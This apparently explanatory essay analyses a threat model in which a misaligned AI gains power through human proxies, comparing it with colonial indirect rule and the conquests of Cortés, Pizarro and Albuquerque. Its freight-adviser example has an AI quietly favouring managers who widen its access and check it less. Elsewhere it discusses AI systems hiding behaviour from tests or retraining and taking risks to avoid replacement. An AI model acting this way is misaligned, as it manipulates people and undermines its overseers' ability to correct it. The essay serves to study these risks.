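# How an AI system could gain power through human proxies, and what the history of indirect rule shows

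## What it means for an AI system to act through people

Indirect rule is government by an outside power through local rulers who keep their office and some of their authority, while direct rule is government by the outside power's own officials. At the start of the twentieth century, British forces under Frederick Lugard conquered the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria. Lugard had too few men and too little money to run such a large territory with Britons, so the British kept control of armed force, taxation and foreign relations and left most other government to the emirs who already ruled there. Scholars now stress that colonial governments mixed direct and indirect rule more than their own theorists admitted. Still, indirect rule is attractive because a few outsiders can govern a large population if some people inside it gain from cooperating.

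Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI think an AI system could gain power in a similar way. The *patron* is the empire or AI system that supplies the benefits and whose aims the arrangement serves. An empire acted through *local intermediaries*: rulers, chiefs, officials or brokers from the governed society. An AI system would act through *human proxies*, people whose position or resources it builds up and whose actions serve its aims.

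The worry concerns *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A system's aims are the outcomes its actions steer towards, whether or not it has an inner life. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. The outcome people fear most is an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer remove them.

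### The threat model in four steps

A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about, broken into parts that people can check separately. This one has four:

1. An AI system has aims that its developers and users did not intend.
2. It lacks the legal standing or the physical means to pursue those aims itself.
3. It makes some people more successful: richer, better informed or more influential.
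4. The power of those people comes to serve its aims.

Suppose a freight company gives the same AI adviser to each of its two hundred regional managers. The system forecasts demand, drafts budgets and recommends hires. A quirk of its training has made it favour outcomes in which the company relies on it more and checks it less. It cannot sign a contract or approve its own budget, but it can give better advice to some managers than to others. A manager who grants its requests for access and seldom asks for a second opinion gets its best forecasts, while a manager who audits it gets competent but ordinary ones. After a few years the compliant manager has the best figures in the company. The board promotes that manager to run a division, and later to sit on the committee that decides which AI systems the company buys and who may inspect them. The manager sincerely votes for the system because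 its advice contributed to those good results.

Nobody in this story takes a bribe or breaks a rule. The system does not even need to foresee the committee seat. If it consistently helps whoever widens its access, then over two hundred careers someone useful to it will reach an important position. Compliance and promotion would also go together under an honest adviser, because people who follow good advice tend to do better than people who ignore it. The difference is whether the quality of the help depends on what the person does for the system.

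Each step is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science on general-purpose AI, explains that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers want. For example, a developer who wants a helpful and accurate product may train a model to predict the next word. But an unintended aim does not necessarily call for power. The usual argument that it would is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that money, access and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an argument for catastrophe must also show that a system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goal. This is a strong objection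 to predictions of takeover, but it matters much less for the freight adviser, which needs only a mild preference for wider access. An AI system could therefore cultivate proxies for modest ends even if the sceptics are right about takeover.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) raises a different difficulty by questioning whether the system would need people at all. A weak system could not gain power over people, and a very strong one would have no reason to, because it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range between them the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. AI systems may pass through it as they improve, or any system able to control people may already have stopped needing them. Bales also mentions systems that are strong in some respects and weak in others, which fit the proxy model best. For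 example, a system may forecast better than any manager but be unable to handle physical objects. Greater capability also does not give a system a vote or the right to own land, so its need for people who hold such rights could outlast its need for their work.

An AI system would have reason to help people rather than threaten them, because force invites retaliation, including attempts to shut the system down, and people would have other AI systems helping them. Bales compares this to relations between nations, which can often get the fruits of one another's labour more easily by trade than by war, and which may have less to fear from a trading partner. Since peaceful exchange can leave both sides better off, Bales sees the comparison as a reason to doubt that AI will disempower humans. It is equally a reason to expect that an AI system seeking influence would begin by offering benefits.

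The last step, keeping the proxy useful, is the least obvious. A person whom someone else has made powerful can keep the power and stop cooperating. This is a case of what economists call the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal wants an agent to act on its behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does. Here the patron is the principal and the proxy is the agent. Unless the AI system has some way to keep the proxy useful, it will have made a person powerful without gaining power itself.

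### Kinds of proxy

A *witting proxy* knows whose aims are being served, and an *unwitting proxy* does not. Spies have long worked with both. Southern Illinois University's police department warns in its counterintelligence guidance that people who carry out tasks for a foreign intelligence service may have a seemingly open and legitimate relationship with one of its officers, and that some don't know they are giving information to a foreign service. New Lines Magazine's *You Don't Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence* describes "confidential contacts", such as politicians, scientists and reporters, who have no secrets to pass on. Officers sometimes meet them in plain sight, because a journalist talking to an embassy official attracts little attention. Some contacts end up pressing their own governments to do what Moscow wants, and it then becomes hard to tell whether they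 are witting or unwitting. The same could happen with an AI system's proxies. The freight manager, for example, might notice that the adviser is kinder to people who give it access, and decide not to think about why.

Proxies also differ in what ties them to the patron. A bribed proxy acts in exchange for money or advancement. A persuaded proxy believes that the actions are right, a dependent proxy can no longer do the job without the patron's help, and a coerced proxy acts to avoid a harm that the patron threatens, such as the exposure of a secret. Bribed and coerced proxies can be unwitting. Someone may know that they are taking a bribe, for example, but believe that it comes from a rival firm. A persuaded proxy can also be witting, since a person might sincerely hold that AI systems ought to have more power and work openly to give it to them. The freight manager is mainly dependent, somewhat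 persuaded and almost entirely unwitting, but this could change over a career.

Persuasion is the hardest of these ties to judge. Bales takes a rough definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. People can exert that kind of power by shaping what others want and believe, without those others ever feeling pressure. Whether the people persuaded have lost anything then depends partly on whether the beliefs are true. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as one mark of "situational disempowerment". By that standard, an adviser damages a manager's judgement if it wins the manager's vote by hiding its rivals' better results, but not if it does so with sound forecasts.

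### The servant on paper

An emir under Lugard answered to an outside power that had openly defeated the caliphate. The formal order is reversed in the AI case, because the company owns the AI adviser, the manager gives it instructions, and either could in principle switch it off. Researchers who apply the principal-agent problem to AI therefore usually treat the human as the principal and the AI system as the agent. In the threat model, the manager can also be the adviser's agent, doing what the adviser needs over several years even though it follows the manager's instructions every day. The nearest colonial parallel may be the British residents in India, who were formally envoys to a prince's court but often steered the prince.

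Titles and signatures are therefore poor evidence of who directs whom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme version in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It measures effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and ties it to people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The freight company's board would pass this test if it could still decide to replace the adviser and carry the decision through. It might fail even if it signs every budget. Delegating nearly everything would not necessarily mean failure, because on this account the grave danger begins when people permanently lose the means of revision, not whenever a machine takes over a task.

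The reversal has disadvantages for the AI system too. An empire could send soldiers against a local ruler who defected, but an AI adviser whose proxy defects may have only its usefulness to fall back on. The proxy can also switch the AI system off, while the emir could not shut down the empire.

The threat model also differs from two similar ones. In an AI-enabled coup, the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a person or small group seizes power with AI systems that obey them, so the aims are human from the start. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as machines replace them, without any human or machine having planned it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that the difference between misaligned AI and human misuse matters because a fully aligned system pursues the goals of the people it serves, including malicious people, so alignment alone does not prevent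 a concentration of power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to systems too opaque or too fast to oversee. Rule through human proxies is active, but it could look passive from the outside for a long time.

### AI gaining power and people losing it

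The freight manager ends the story with a better job, more money and more authority, so at least one person has gained power along with the AI system. Much writing on takeover moves quickly from the claim that AI systems will become powerful to the claim that people will become powerless. Bales's main contribution is to show that the second claim needs its own argument.

The gap comes from two meanings of "power". *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. One party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and patients gain years of healthy life. *Power-over* is the ability to direct what others do, and where it is illegitimate, its holder disempowers those subject to it. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns power-to, while the intuition that one side's gain is the other's loss holds for illegitimate power-over.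 Bales points out that an argument that moves from one to the other is invalid. Repairing it requires showing either that AI systems would come to dominate people, or that their ways of getting and using power-to would deprive people of something.

Bales separates three things that people might lose, and the proxy model affects each of them differently.

*Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power, so whether a well-rewarded proxy is dominated depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view, power over a person is legitimate if it benefits them. On a stricter view, which Bales favours, the holder must also exercise the power *for* that person's benefit. The freight adviser does not, so on this view it dominates the manager even if the manager's career goes well.

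*Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life. Proxies seem unlikely to suffer it while the arrangement lasts, and Bales notes that an AI system that employed people might even increase their capacity.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, a definition that is hard to apply to the proxy model. Bales uses the word only for cases in which humans play no central part in the decisions, so even rule by a single human dictator would not count. Under government by proxy, humans would make every decision. Bales says of a related case, in which AI systems steer civilisation by shaping human preferences and beliefs, that it is not disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. Anyone claiming that humanity has lost its influence in such a world would have to consider why people make the decisions they do, as well as who makes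 them.

How much people lose also depends on how broad the system's goals are. Bales contrasts narrowly scoped goals, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, with broadly scoped goals that cover long periods and large scales. An adviser that cares only about its place in one company could keep proxies for years without threatening anyone outside the firm. Takeover requires a goal broad enough to make controlling a whole society worthwhile, and Bales considers the existing arguments that AI systems will have such goals, and the capabilities to match, speculative.

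People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that disruption by AI can be enough to destroy that ability. They add that control is always relative to a particular party and a particular level. The promoted manager may be in full control of a career while the shareholders have lost control of the company, so whether humans have lost control depends on which humans are meant and what they are trying to control.

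### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence is relevant to all four steps. Histories of empire can establish that patrons with few people of their own have governed through others, and can show in detail what kept these arrangements going and what exposed them. But those patrons were humans who had armies and could be seen, and the histories offer no evidence about whether an AI system would have unintended aims.

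Formal models show what would happen if a patron and a proxy each pursued their own interests under stated conditions. They can show that an arrangement that looks stable would break down, or the reverse, but their conclusions are only as reliable as the conditions they assume. Statistical studies test such reasoning against many rulers and territories, which reduces the risk of generalizing from one vivid case. But rulers chose where to govern indirectly, so it is hard to tell whether indirect rule caused an outcome or whether the circumstances that led rulers to choose it did.

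Written scenarios of AI takeover show whether someone can describe a path to takeover without an obvious gap. They don't measure how likely the path is, and a detailed story tends to feel more probable than it is.

Experiments test the mechanism most directly because researchers can vary what an AI system offers or says and watch what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave in real use, and that models can behave differently in training and in deployment. People may also behave differently when a few dollars are at stake than when their careers are. Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by searching large collections of ordinary conversations, like the one behind *Who's in Charge?*, for users who treat an assistant as an authority. But deference alone does not show whether there was any aim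 behind the advice.

A recorded incident can prove that something is possible, but it can seldom settle what the AI system was trying to achieve or how often similar things occur. Somebody has to notice an incident for it to be recorded, so known cases will lean towards clumsy attempts and people who knew or suspected what was happening, and will include few proxies like the freight manager.

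## Conquest through local allies, and the lesson drawn for AI

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces defeated two American empires and seized some of the most valuable ports in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that an AI system could take over in a similar way, even if it started with little power and its technology was not far ahead of everyone else's. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, is not a historian and based the post on Wikipedia articles, but it drew a long debate. Whether the argument holds depends largely on why local people helped the conquerors.

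### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, defying his Spanish superiors. The Mexica, now usually called the Aztecs, ruled much of central Mexico from the island city of Tenochtitlan and collected tribute from the towns they had conquered. One of these was Cempoala, near the coast. When Mexica tax collectors arrived there, Cortés promised to protect the town, then released the collectors with a friendly message for their emperor. According to the American Historical Association's *Divisions and Conflicts between the Tlaxcalans and the Mexicas*, he meant to play the two sides against each other until he knew whom to trust.

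Cortés next approached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four small states that the Mexica had never absorbed. *La República de Los Indios*, a 2024 history thesis by Ocon, describes a recent war in which a Mexica siege had cut off Tlaxcala's salt and other imports. Even so, only some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted an alliance with the Spaniards. Others wanted to attack them, because they might be friends of the Mexica or become a new rival. The council decided to offer friendship and attack anyway. If the attack failed, Tlaxcala could accept the alliance and blame the fighting on other groups. The two sides fought for about 20 days before making a truce, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

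The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Mexica and strengthen their own state. They gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting, food and a refuge, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021). The Spaniards needed the refuge in the summer of 1520. Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and taken the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In May 1520 his men massacred unarmed people at the city's main temple. The city rose against them, and the surviving Spaniards fought their way out and fled to Tlaxcala.

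The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed the Spaniards at that point, but instead they demanded more in return for their help. *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (Navarrete, 2021) dates the new terms from October 1520. According to the sixteenth-century chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo (summarized in Noticonquista, 2020), Cortés offered Tlaxcala part of everything they conquered, naming the nearby cities of Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeyac. But Muñoz Camargo wrote decades later, when Tlaxcala was using its war record to bargain with the Spanish crown, so he had a reason to remember the promises as generous.

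The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521 and ended on 13 August. Tlaxcalans also fought in other Spanish wars, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Tlaxcala did not inherit the Mexica empire, but it fared better than most of Spain's allies. The king pledged it autonomy in 1535, and it remained a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. Tlaxcalans had to keep defending these privileges. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, which displays a collection of royal concessions to them dated 1732 to 1808, explains that they spent centuries reminding the crown of their services to Cortés.

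### Pizarro, Atahualpa and Manco Inca

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his brother Huáscar. Atahualpa let the Spaniards approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months Inca officials kept obeying their captive emperor, and therefore Pizarro, until Pizarro had Atahualpa killed in 1533.

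Pizarro then needed other supporters and found them on the losing side of the civil war. Manco Inca, a young prince from Cuzco, the capital, wanted Atahualpa's generals out of the city and the throne for himself. He brought Pizarro troops and a welcome in Cuzco, and as emperor he let the Spaniards give orders in his name. In return he received the title but little power. Pizarro's brothers imprisoned him and demanded gold. In 1536 he escaped, raised a large army and besieged Cuzco.

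Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but they could not retake the city. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that Manco would probably have eliminated Pizarro's forces if other Andeans had not helped them. Fewer than 1,000 Andeans fought on the Spanish side when the siege began. That number later rose to more than 4,000 because two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his faction changed sides. Manco withdrew to the mountains, where his successors held out until 1572.

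Any patron risks a defection like Manco's revolt. The Spaniards survived it partly because other members of his family wanted to replace him. An AI system would be similarly protected if several people were competing for its help. If it lost one proxy, it could offer the same benefits to that person's rivals.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut competitors out of its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and received more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. His opponents were richer and far more numerous, and in several battles they had more cannons. He captured Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and Malacca, on the sea route to China, in 1511. He failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and he gained lasting control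 of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in writing that he completed the plan by 1513.

Albuquerque's allies had local reasons to help. The ruler of Cochin, in southern India, wanted protection from Calicut, a stronger neighbour. He gave the Portuguese a port, pepper and land for a fort, and he kept his throne under their protection. At Goa, a Hindu sea captain named Timoji wanted to drive out the sultanate of Bijapur, which ruled the city. He encouraged Albuquerque to attack, joined in with his own men and received a post administering the surrounding lands, though he later fell from favour.

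Since the Portuguese wanted ports rather than whole kingdoms, their allies generally risked less than Manco or the Tlaxcalans. This makes Albuquerque a weaker precedent for taking over a society. A critic in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* called the Portuguese very minor players in India who had picked up some disputed territory at its edges. But the Portuguese case does show that outsiders with local help can hold a few positions that many other people depend on. An AI system might also find such positions useful, like the committee seat in the freight company.

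### Whose war was it?

For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. These numbers roughly agree with Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), which gives about a thousand Spaniards at the end of the siege, less than 1% of the attackers. The totals are uncertain because many come from people with a reason to exaggerate.

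By the figures in Kokotajlo's post, the two armies that fought in 1521 were of similar size, so Cortés had joined one side of a fairly even war. The post's claim that he had about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan is flawed because it counts only the men who landed with him.

Many historians now think the conquest was mainly a war by Cortés's allies against the Mexica. A review in Publishers Weekly summarizes Restall's view that it was "in many respects a civil war between natives". Navarrete describes a coalition of separate armies, each with its own commanders and aims. Chalco wanted to free itself from the Mexica, who had conquered it 50 years earlier, and Huexotzinco had lost its freedom only a decade before. Texcoco, a partner of the Mexica, saw a chance to increase its own power. The allies agreed on little except wanting to defeat the Mexica.

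Navarrete doubts that Cortés could have commanded such a coalition. He needed its food to survive, and he knew the region only from what his allies told him through his interpreter, a Native woman named Malintzin. He also seems to have lost the main argument about strategy. Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly and recover the treasure he had left there. His allies preferred to spend months detaching the towns that paid tribute to the Mexica, which let them install friendly rulers along the way. Their strategy broke up the tribute network that Cortés had hoped to take over intact.

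The allies could also leave. At the end of June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68 more, whom they executed. Tens of thousands of allied fighters then went home, according to *The three greatest myths*. They came back in July, when the defenders were losing ground.

The case that Native allies were fighting a war of their own is strong for central Mexico, but it does not automatically extend to every Spanish conquest. Sullivan (2024), in *Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán*, examines a claim that large numbers of Native allies from outside Yucatán were essential to its conquest. One historian's estimates of how many came from a single town, Azcapotzalco, ranged from several hundred to several thousand, but Sullivan finds that no known document gives a number. Sullivan accepts that allies played a key role at Tenochtitlan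 but concludes that allies from outside Yucatán played a fairly limited role in the conquest of Yucatán.

If Navarrete is right, it is misleading to think of Cortés in 1521 as a patron with Tlaxcalan proxies. The Tlaxcalans fed, sheltered and guided him and used his soldiers against their enemy, so they had good reason to think that he was working for them. The Spanish crown became the patron later. Few of the allies foresaw this, Carballo suggests, because in their experience a victorious city taxed its subjects but left them to manage their own politics, religion and economy. Their bargain was reasonable by those rules, but Spain was starting to build an empire with much more direct control.

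This may be the most useful part of the history for thinking about AI. A group that uses an AI system to defeat its rivals could be entirely right that the system is serving it, and stop being right only once the rivals are gone.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was responding to a common picture of AI takeover. In this picture an AI system begins in a laboratory with no army and little money, so it would need almost magical technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquests are supposed to be a counterexample. The argument has five steps:

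1. A few small forces, with a tiny share of the world's resources, gained control of large regions within years.
2. They had better technology than their opponents, but the advantage was modest. Opponents could still kill men in armour, and the Spaniards had few guns.
3. Technology alone therefore cannot explain the result. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.
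4. The rest of the explanation is strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors found allies, exploited divisions and judged well when they could get away with breaking a promise.
5. An AI system that was somewhat better than people at these things could therefore win too, without any extraordinary technology.

In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. A challenger has to become the best available "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The challenger does not have to beat everyone at once, because each victory attracts allies who can help with the next.

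This leads Kokotajlo to imagine an AI takeover carried out through people. Humans fight other humans rather than robots, and the side with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down those who do not.

The second step is weaker than it looks. After reading more history, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology in Mexico and judged that the small warships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan were extremely important and perhaps necessary. The Mexica learned quickly, but they had only months to work out how to fight cavalry, which Old World armies had dealt with for many centuries. An advantage doesn't have to be magical to be decisive, but the "modest" advantage an AI system would need might have to be quite large.

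The argument explains least about its final step, from adviser to ruler, which in Mexico took far longer than the war. When Tenochtitlan fell, Texcoco and Tlaxcala, not the thousand Spaniards, were in the best position to dominate the region. *The three greatest myths* counts another 26 years of campaigns in and around the former empire, in which Native fighters continued to outnumber the Spaniards beside them. Spanish control then grew through long-term indirect rule, the arrival of more settlers and, eventually, the replacement of many of the local rulers who had made that control possible. The siege is therefore much stronger evidence that an outsider can help a faction win than that the outsider will end up ruling that faction.

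### Did disease do the work?

Critics objected most strongly that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, in the middle of the war. It probably reached the Andes before Pizarro did, killing the emperor Huayna Capac and setting off the civil war between his sons. If epidemics had already broken these societies, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small group can do with diplomacy and slightly better technology.

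Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque and that in Mexico it killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. Kokotajlo also argued that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. The critics answered that such an empire would be more than 90% weaker, because it would also have lost its leaders and its ability to organize. Kokotajlo conceded part of the point and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the post's conclusion, but withdrew it in a later note after reading three long history books.

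The withdrawal is not very strong evidence. Before reading the first of the books, a nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, Kokotajlo published predictions in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. In one, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance of concluding that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and later marked this prediction as correct. Publishing the predictions first was good practice, but Kokotajlo also graded them, using vague criteria. One commenter also warned that a nineteenth-century book was a poor guide and recommended Restall's.

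Tlaxcala joined Cortés in September 1519, months before smallpox arrived, so disease cannot explain how he gained his most important ally. It may well explain part of the victory, since the defenders of Tenochtitlan were suffering from hunger and smallpox while they fought. In Peru, the effects of disease and political division are much harder to separate, because the epidemic probably helped create the division that Pizarro exploited. An AI system looking for proxies would need divisions of this kind, but they can arise without an epidemic, as the one between Tlaxcala and the Mexica did.

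### The expeditions that failed

Choosing only successful conquerors can make conquest look easy. Kokotajlo answers that three such successes, from one corner of Europe within a few decades, are unlikely to be luck. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were no other great American empires that the Spaniards tried and failed to conquer. Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque before writing the post, but predicted a third case and then found him. When an audience member at the 2020 talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

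But Yucatán is a better test. Francisco de Montejo landed there in 1527 with up to 275 men and 50 horses, more soldiers than Pizarro had and more horses than Cortés had landed with. Sullivan describes how hunger, disease and Maya resistance defeated the expedition. Montejo tried again from about 1530. The Maya drove his men from the east coast and besieged their new town at Chichén Itzá until the Spaniards abandoned it. By early 1535, the Spaniards had left the peninsula.

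A third invasion, from 1541, brought most of Yucatán under Spanish control. Historians have given several reasons. The Spaniards had up to three times as many men, most of them experienced, and they protected their supply lines. They also tried harder to recruit local Maya allies, and imported diseases had by then weakened Maya resistance.

Montejo's failures are evidence that a few hundred Spaniards could not be expected to win. The third attempt fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much the local allies mattered. A critic of Kokotajlo's suggested another reason for the difference, which is that the Maya had no single empire to capture and their fragmentation made them more resilient. If so, a society where power is widely spread may be harder for an AI system to take over through a few well-placed people, even though its divisions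 would give the system more potential allies.

Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and a few successes are enough to show that. They do not show how often an attempt would succeed, which would also matter to an AI system deciding whether to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk often assume that takeover would be very easy for the system. Without that assumption, the choice to seek power becomes much more complicated. Kokotajlo's argument lowers the estimate of how much ability takeover requires, but a system with only that much ability would face a serious chance of failure.

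Cortés attacked despite poor odds partly because retreat was worse. According to HistoryNet, he probably faced execution for disobeying orders, and showing weakness would have alienated his allies. An AI system that expected its developers to replace it might similarly have little to lose from a risky attempt to gain power.

### Experience and support from home

The conquerors had practice. The Spaniards had already fought in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent about a century attacking ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened in Mexico. No AI system has experience of taking over a society, so an AI might lack this advantage.

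Kokotajlo replies that greater intelligence might make up for a lack of experience. He also argues that if the conquerors had no real advantage in cunning, their victories make the conclusion stronger, because an AI system would not need that advantage either. This second reply is hasty, because if cunning did not produce the victories, something else did. That might have been cavalry, smallpox or a local war already under way, and an AI system might have none of these. The objection is stronger on Navarrete's account, which attributes most of the strategic skill to the allies.

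People today can also read about earlier conquests, which the Incas could not. An AI system could learn from Pizarro's methods, but so could anyone trying to stop it, so it is less likely to surprise its opponents as he did.

The conquerors also had states behind them. Kokotajlo gives this little weight because Spain and Portugal committed only a small part of their strength and Cortés was acting illegally. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and absorbed the survivors into his army. But Kokotajlo acknowledges that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences by claiming to represent a powerful king. An AI system could try a similar bluff by telling people that every future system would give the same advice, so they might as well cooperate now.

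A home state also allowed the conquerors to fail and return, an advantage that is harder to fake. Montejo sailed to Mexico for more men and supplies after his first defeat, and the third invasion succeeded. An AI system whose plan was discovered might not get a second attempt, because its developers could change or withdraw every copy they controlled. Its chances would be better if copies were running where the developers could not reach them, or if a company or government protected it because it was useful.

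### How an AI system differs from a conquistador

Some of the differences favour the people dealing with an AI system. The Tlaxcalans had to judge Cortés from his behaviour and what others told them, and they couldn't run repeated trials to find out how he would treat his allies after winning. Developers can read records of what an AI system has done and examine its internal workings, although their methods for interpreting those workings are imperfect. They can also test copies of the system. For example, they could place a thousand copies of the freight adviser in slightly different offices and check whether managers who grant it more access get better forecasts. However, a system that recognizes the test might behave better than usual.

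Developers can also retrain a system, which changes what it tends to do. The Tlaxcalans could bargain with Cortés, threaten him or fight him, but they could not change what he wanted. Retraining could still fail, or teach a system to hide the behaviour its developers were trying to remove.

The Tlaxcalans had something close to an off switch for the Spanish expedition, although the power to switch an AI system off seems like the greatest difference between the two cases. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards arrived in Tlaxcalan territory wounded, defeated and dependent on the Tlaxcalans for food. The Tlaxcalans could probably have ended the expedition, but they kept the alliance on better terms because they still wanted to defeat the Mexica. People who depend on an AI system to beat a competitor could make the same choice, even after they begin to distrust it.

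Other differences favour the AI system. Cortés was one man, and he needed interpreters to negotiate with local leaders. An AI system can run in many copies and talk to millions of people at once, each in their own language. It could offer help widely and put more effort into the people who responded in useful ways, rather than having to find an ally like Tlaxcala by chance. It could also advise both sides of a dispute for years, whereas Cortés courted two sides only briefly at Cempoala.

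However, many copies of an AI system do not automatically coordinate. The conquistadors fought among themselves, and Pizarro's conquest of Peru turned into a civil war between Spaniards. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that AI systems might compete fiercely and still defeat humanity. But the Spaniards shared a language, a king and a fear of losing everything they had gained, and separate AI systems might have no comparable reason to cooperate. To coordinate, they would need a way to communicate or a tendency to act alike, and developers could look for both.

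Finally, the conquistadors' allies could at least see that their partners wanted familiar things, such as gold, land, labour and titles, and could use these in a bargain. An AI system's unintended aims could be much stranger. If the system wanted something that people hardly valued, they might give it away for little in return and only later find out what they had made possible.

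## How empires kept local rulers cooperative

Cortés and the Tlaxcalans needed each other for about two years before Tenochtitlan fell. The rulers of Hyderabad, in south-central India, worked with the British for almost 150 years, even through wars, debts and the loss of some of their best land. To have lasting influence through people, an AI system would need an arrangement more like Hyderabad's.

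### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Older theories of imperialism mostly attributed it to causes within Europe. The British historian Ronald Robinson challenged them in a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He asked how a handful of European officials had controlled large and varied societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small groups of nationalists later persuaded them to leave. Robinson thought that the cooperation of people inside those societies, which he called collaboration, explained both.

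European empires relied on local partners from the start because Europeans could seldom afford to send enough soldiers and administrators. How far the empires expanded depended on whom they could find to work with. Where local partners kept trade open and debts paid, Europeans often had no need to annex territory.

In Robinson's account, a local intermediary had to keep two bargains at once, one with the Europeans, who wanted taxes, trade and order, and one with his own people, who wanted protection and respect for their customs. If he gave the Europeans too much, he lost his followers and was no longer useful to the Europeans. Colonial officials therefore had to limit their demands to what intermediaries could deliver. They could also shift favours from one group to another to keep their opponents from uniting. In Robinson's theory, empires ended when officials ran out of people willing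 to make such bargains.

In *Cooperation and Empire*, a volume of case studies from five European empires, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues concede that the theory may have been partly a truism, though one that most earlier historians had ignored. The idea of the two bargains is more than a truism, because it implies that a patron can destroy an arrangement by demanding too much. The editors also describe how colonial states could undermine themselves without nationalist pressure. In the late nineteenth century, these states replaced many chiefs with bureaucrats and so lost touch with the people they governed.

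Robinson wrote mostly about elites and high politics, so the volume's editors add clerks, soldiers, interpreters, teachers and women in marriages between colonizers and colonized people. They also think he separated the two groups too sharply, since many people worked inside colonial institutions and against them at the same time.

The editors also object to his word "collaboration", which reminds German and French readers of the people who worked with Nazi occupiers. It suggests treason to a nation, although many of the people it describes lived before their nations existed. The editors prefer "cooperation", which allows for bargaining by the weaker side, but they admit that it can make exploitation sound friendly. Colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, and their officials often used coercion to obtain the statements of consent they sent home.

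The editors reserve the term "collaboration" for people who served an empire knowing that it would wreck the existing order. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s even though he described how their misrule was draining Bengal's wealth. Almost all colonial intermediaries knew who their patron was, so they would count as witting proxies. They differed in how well they foresaw what the patron would do later, and a witting proxy of an AI system could be just as wrong about what the system would do.

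### From petitioner to adviser at Hyderabad

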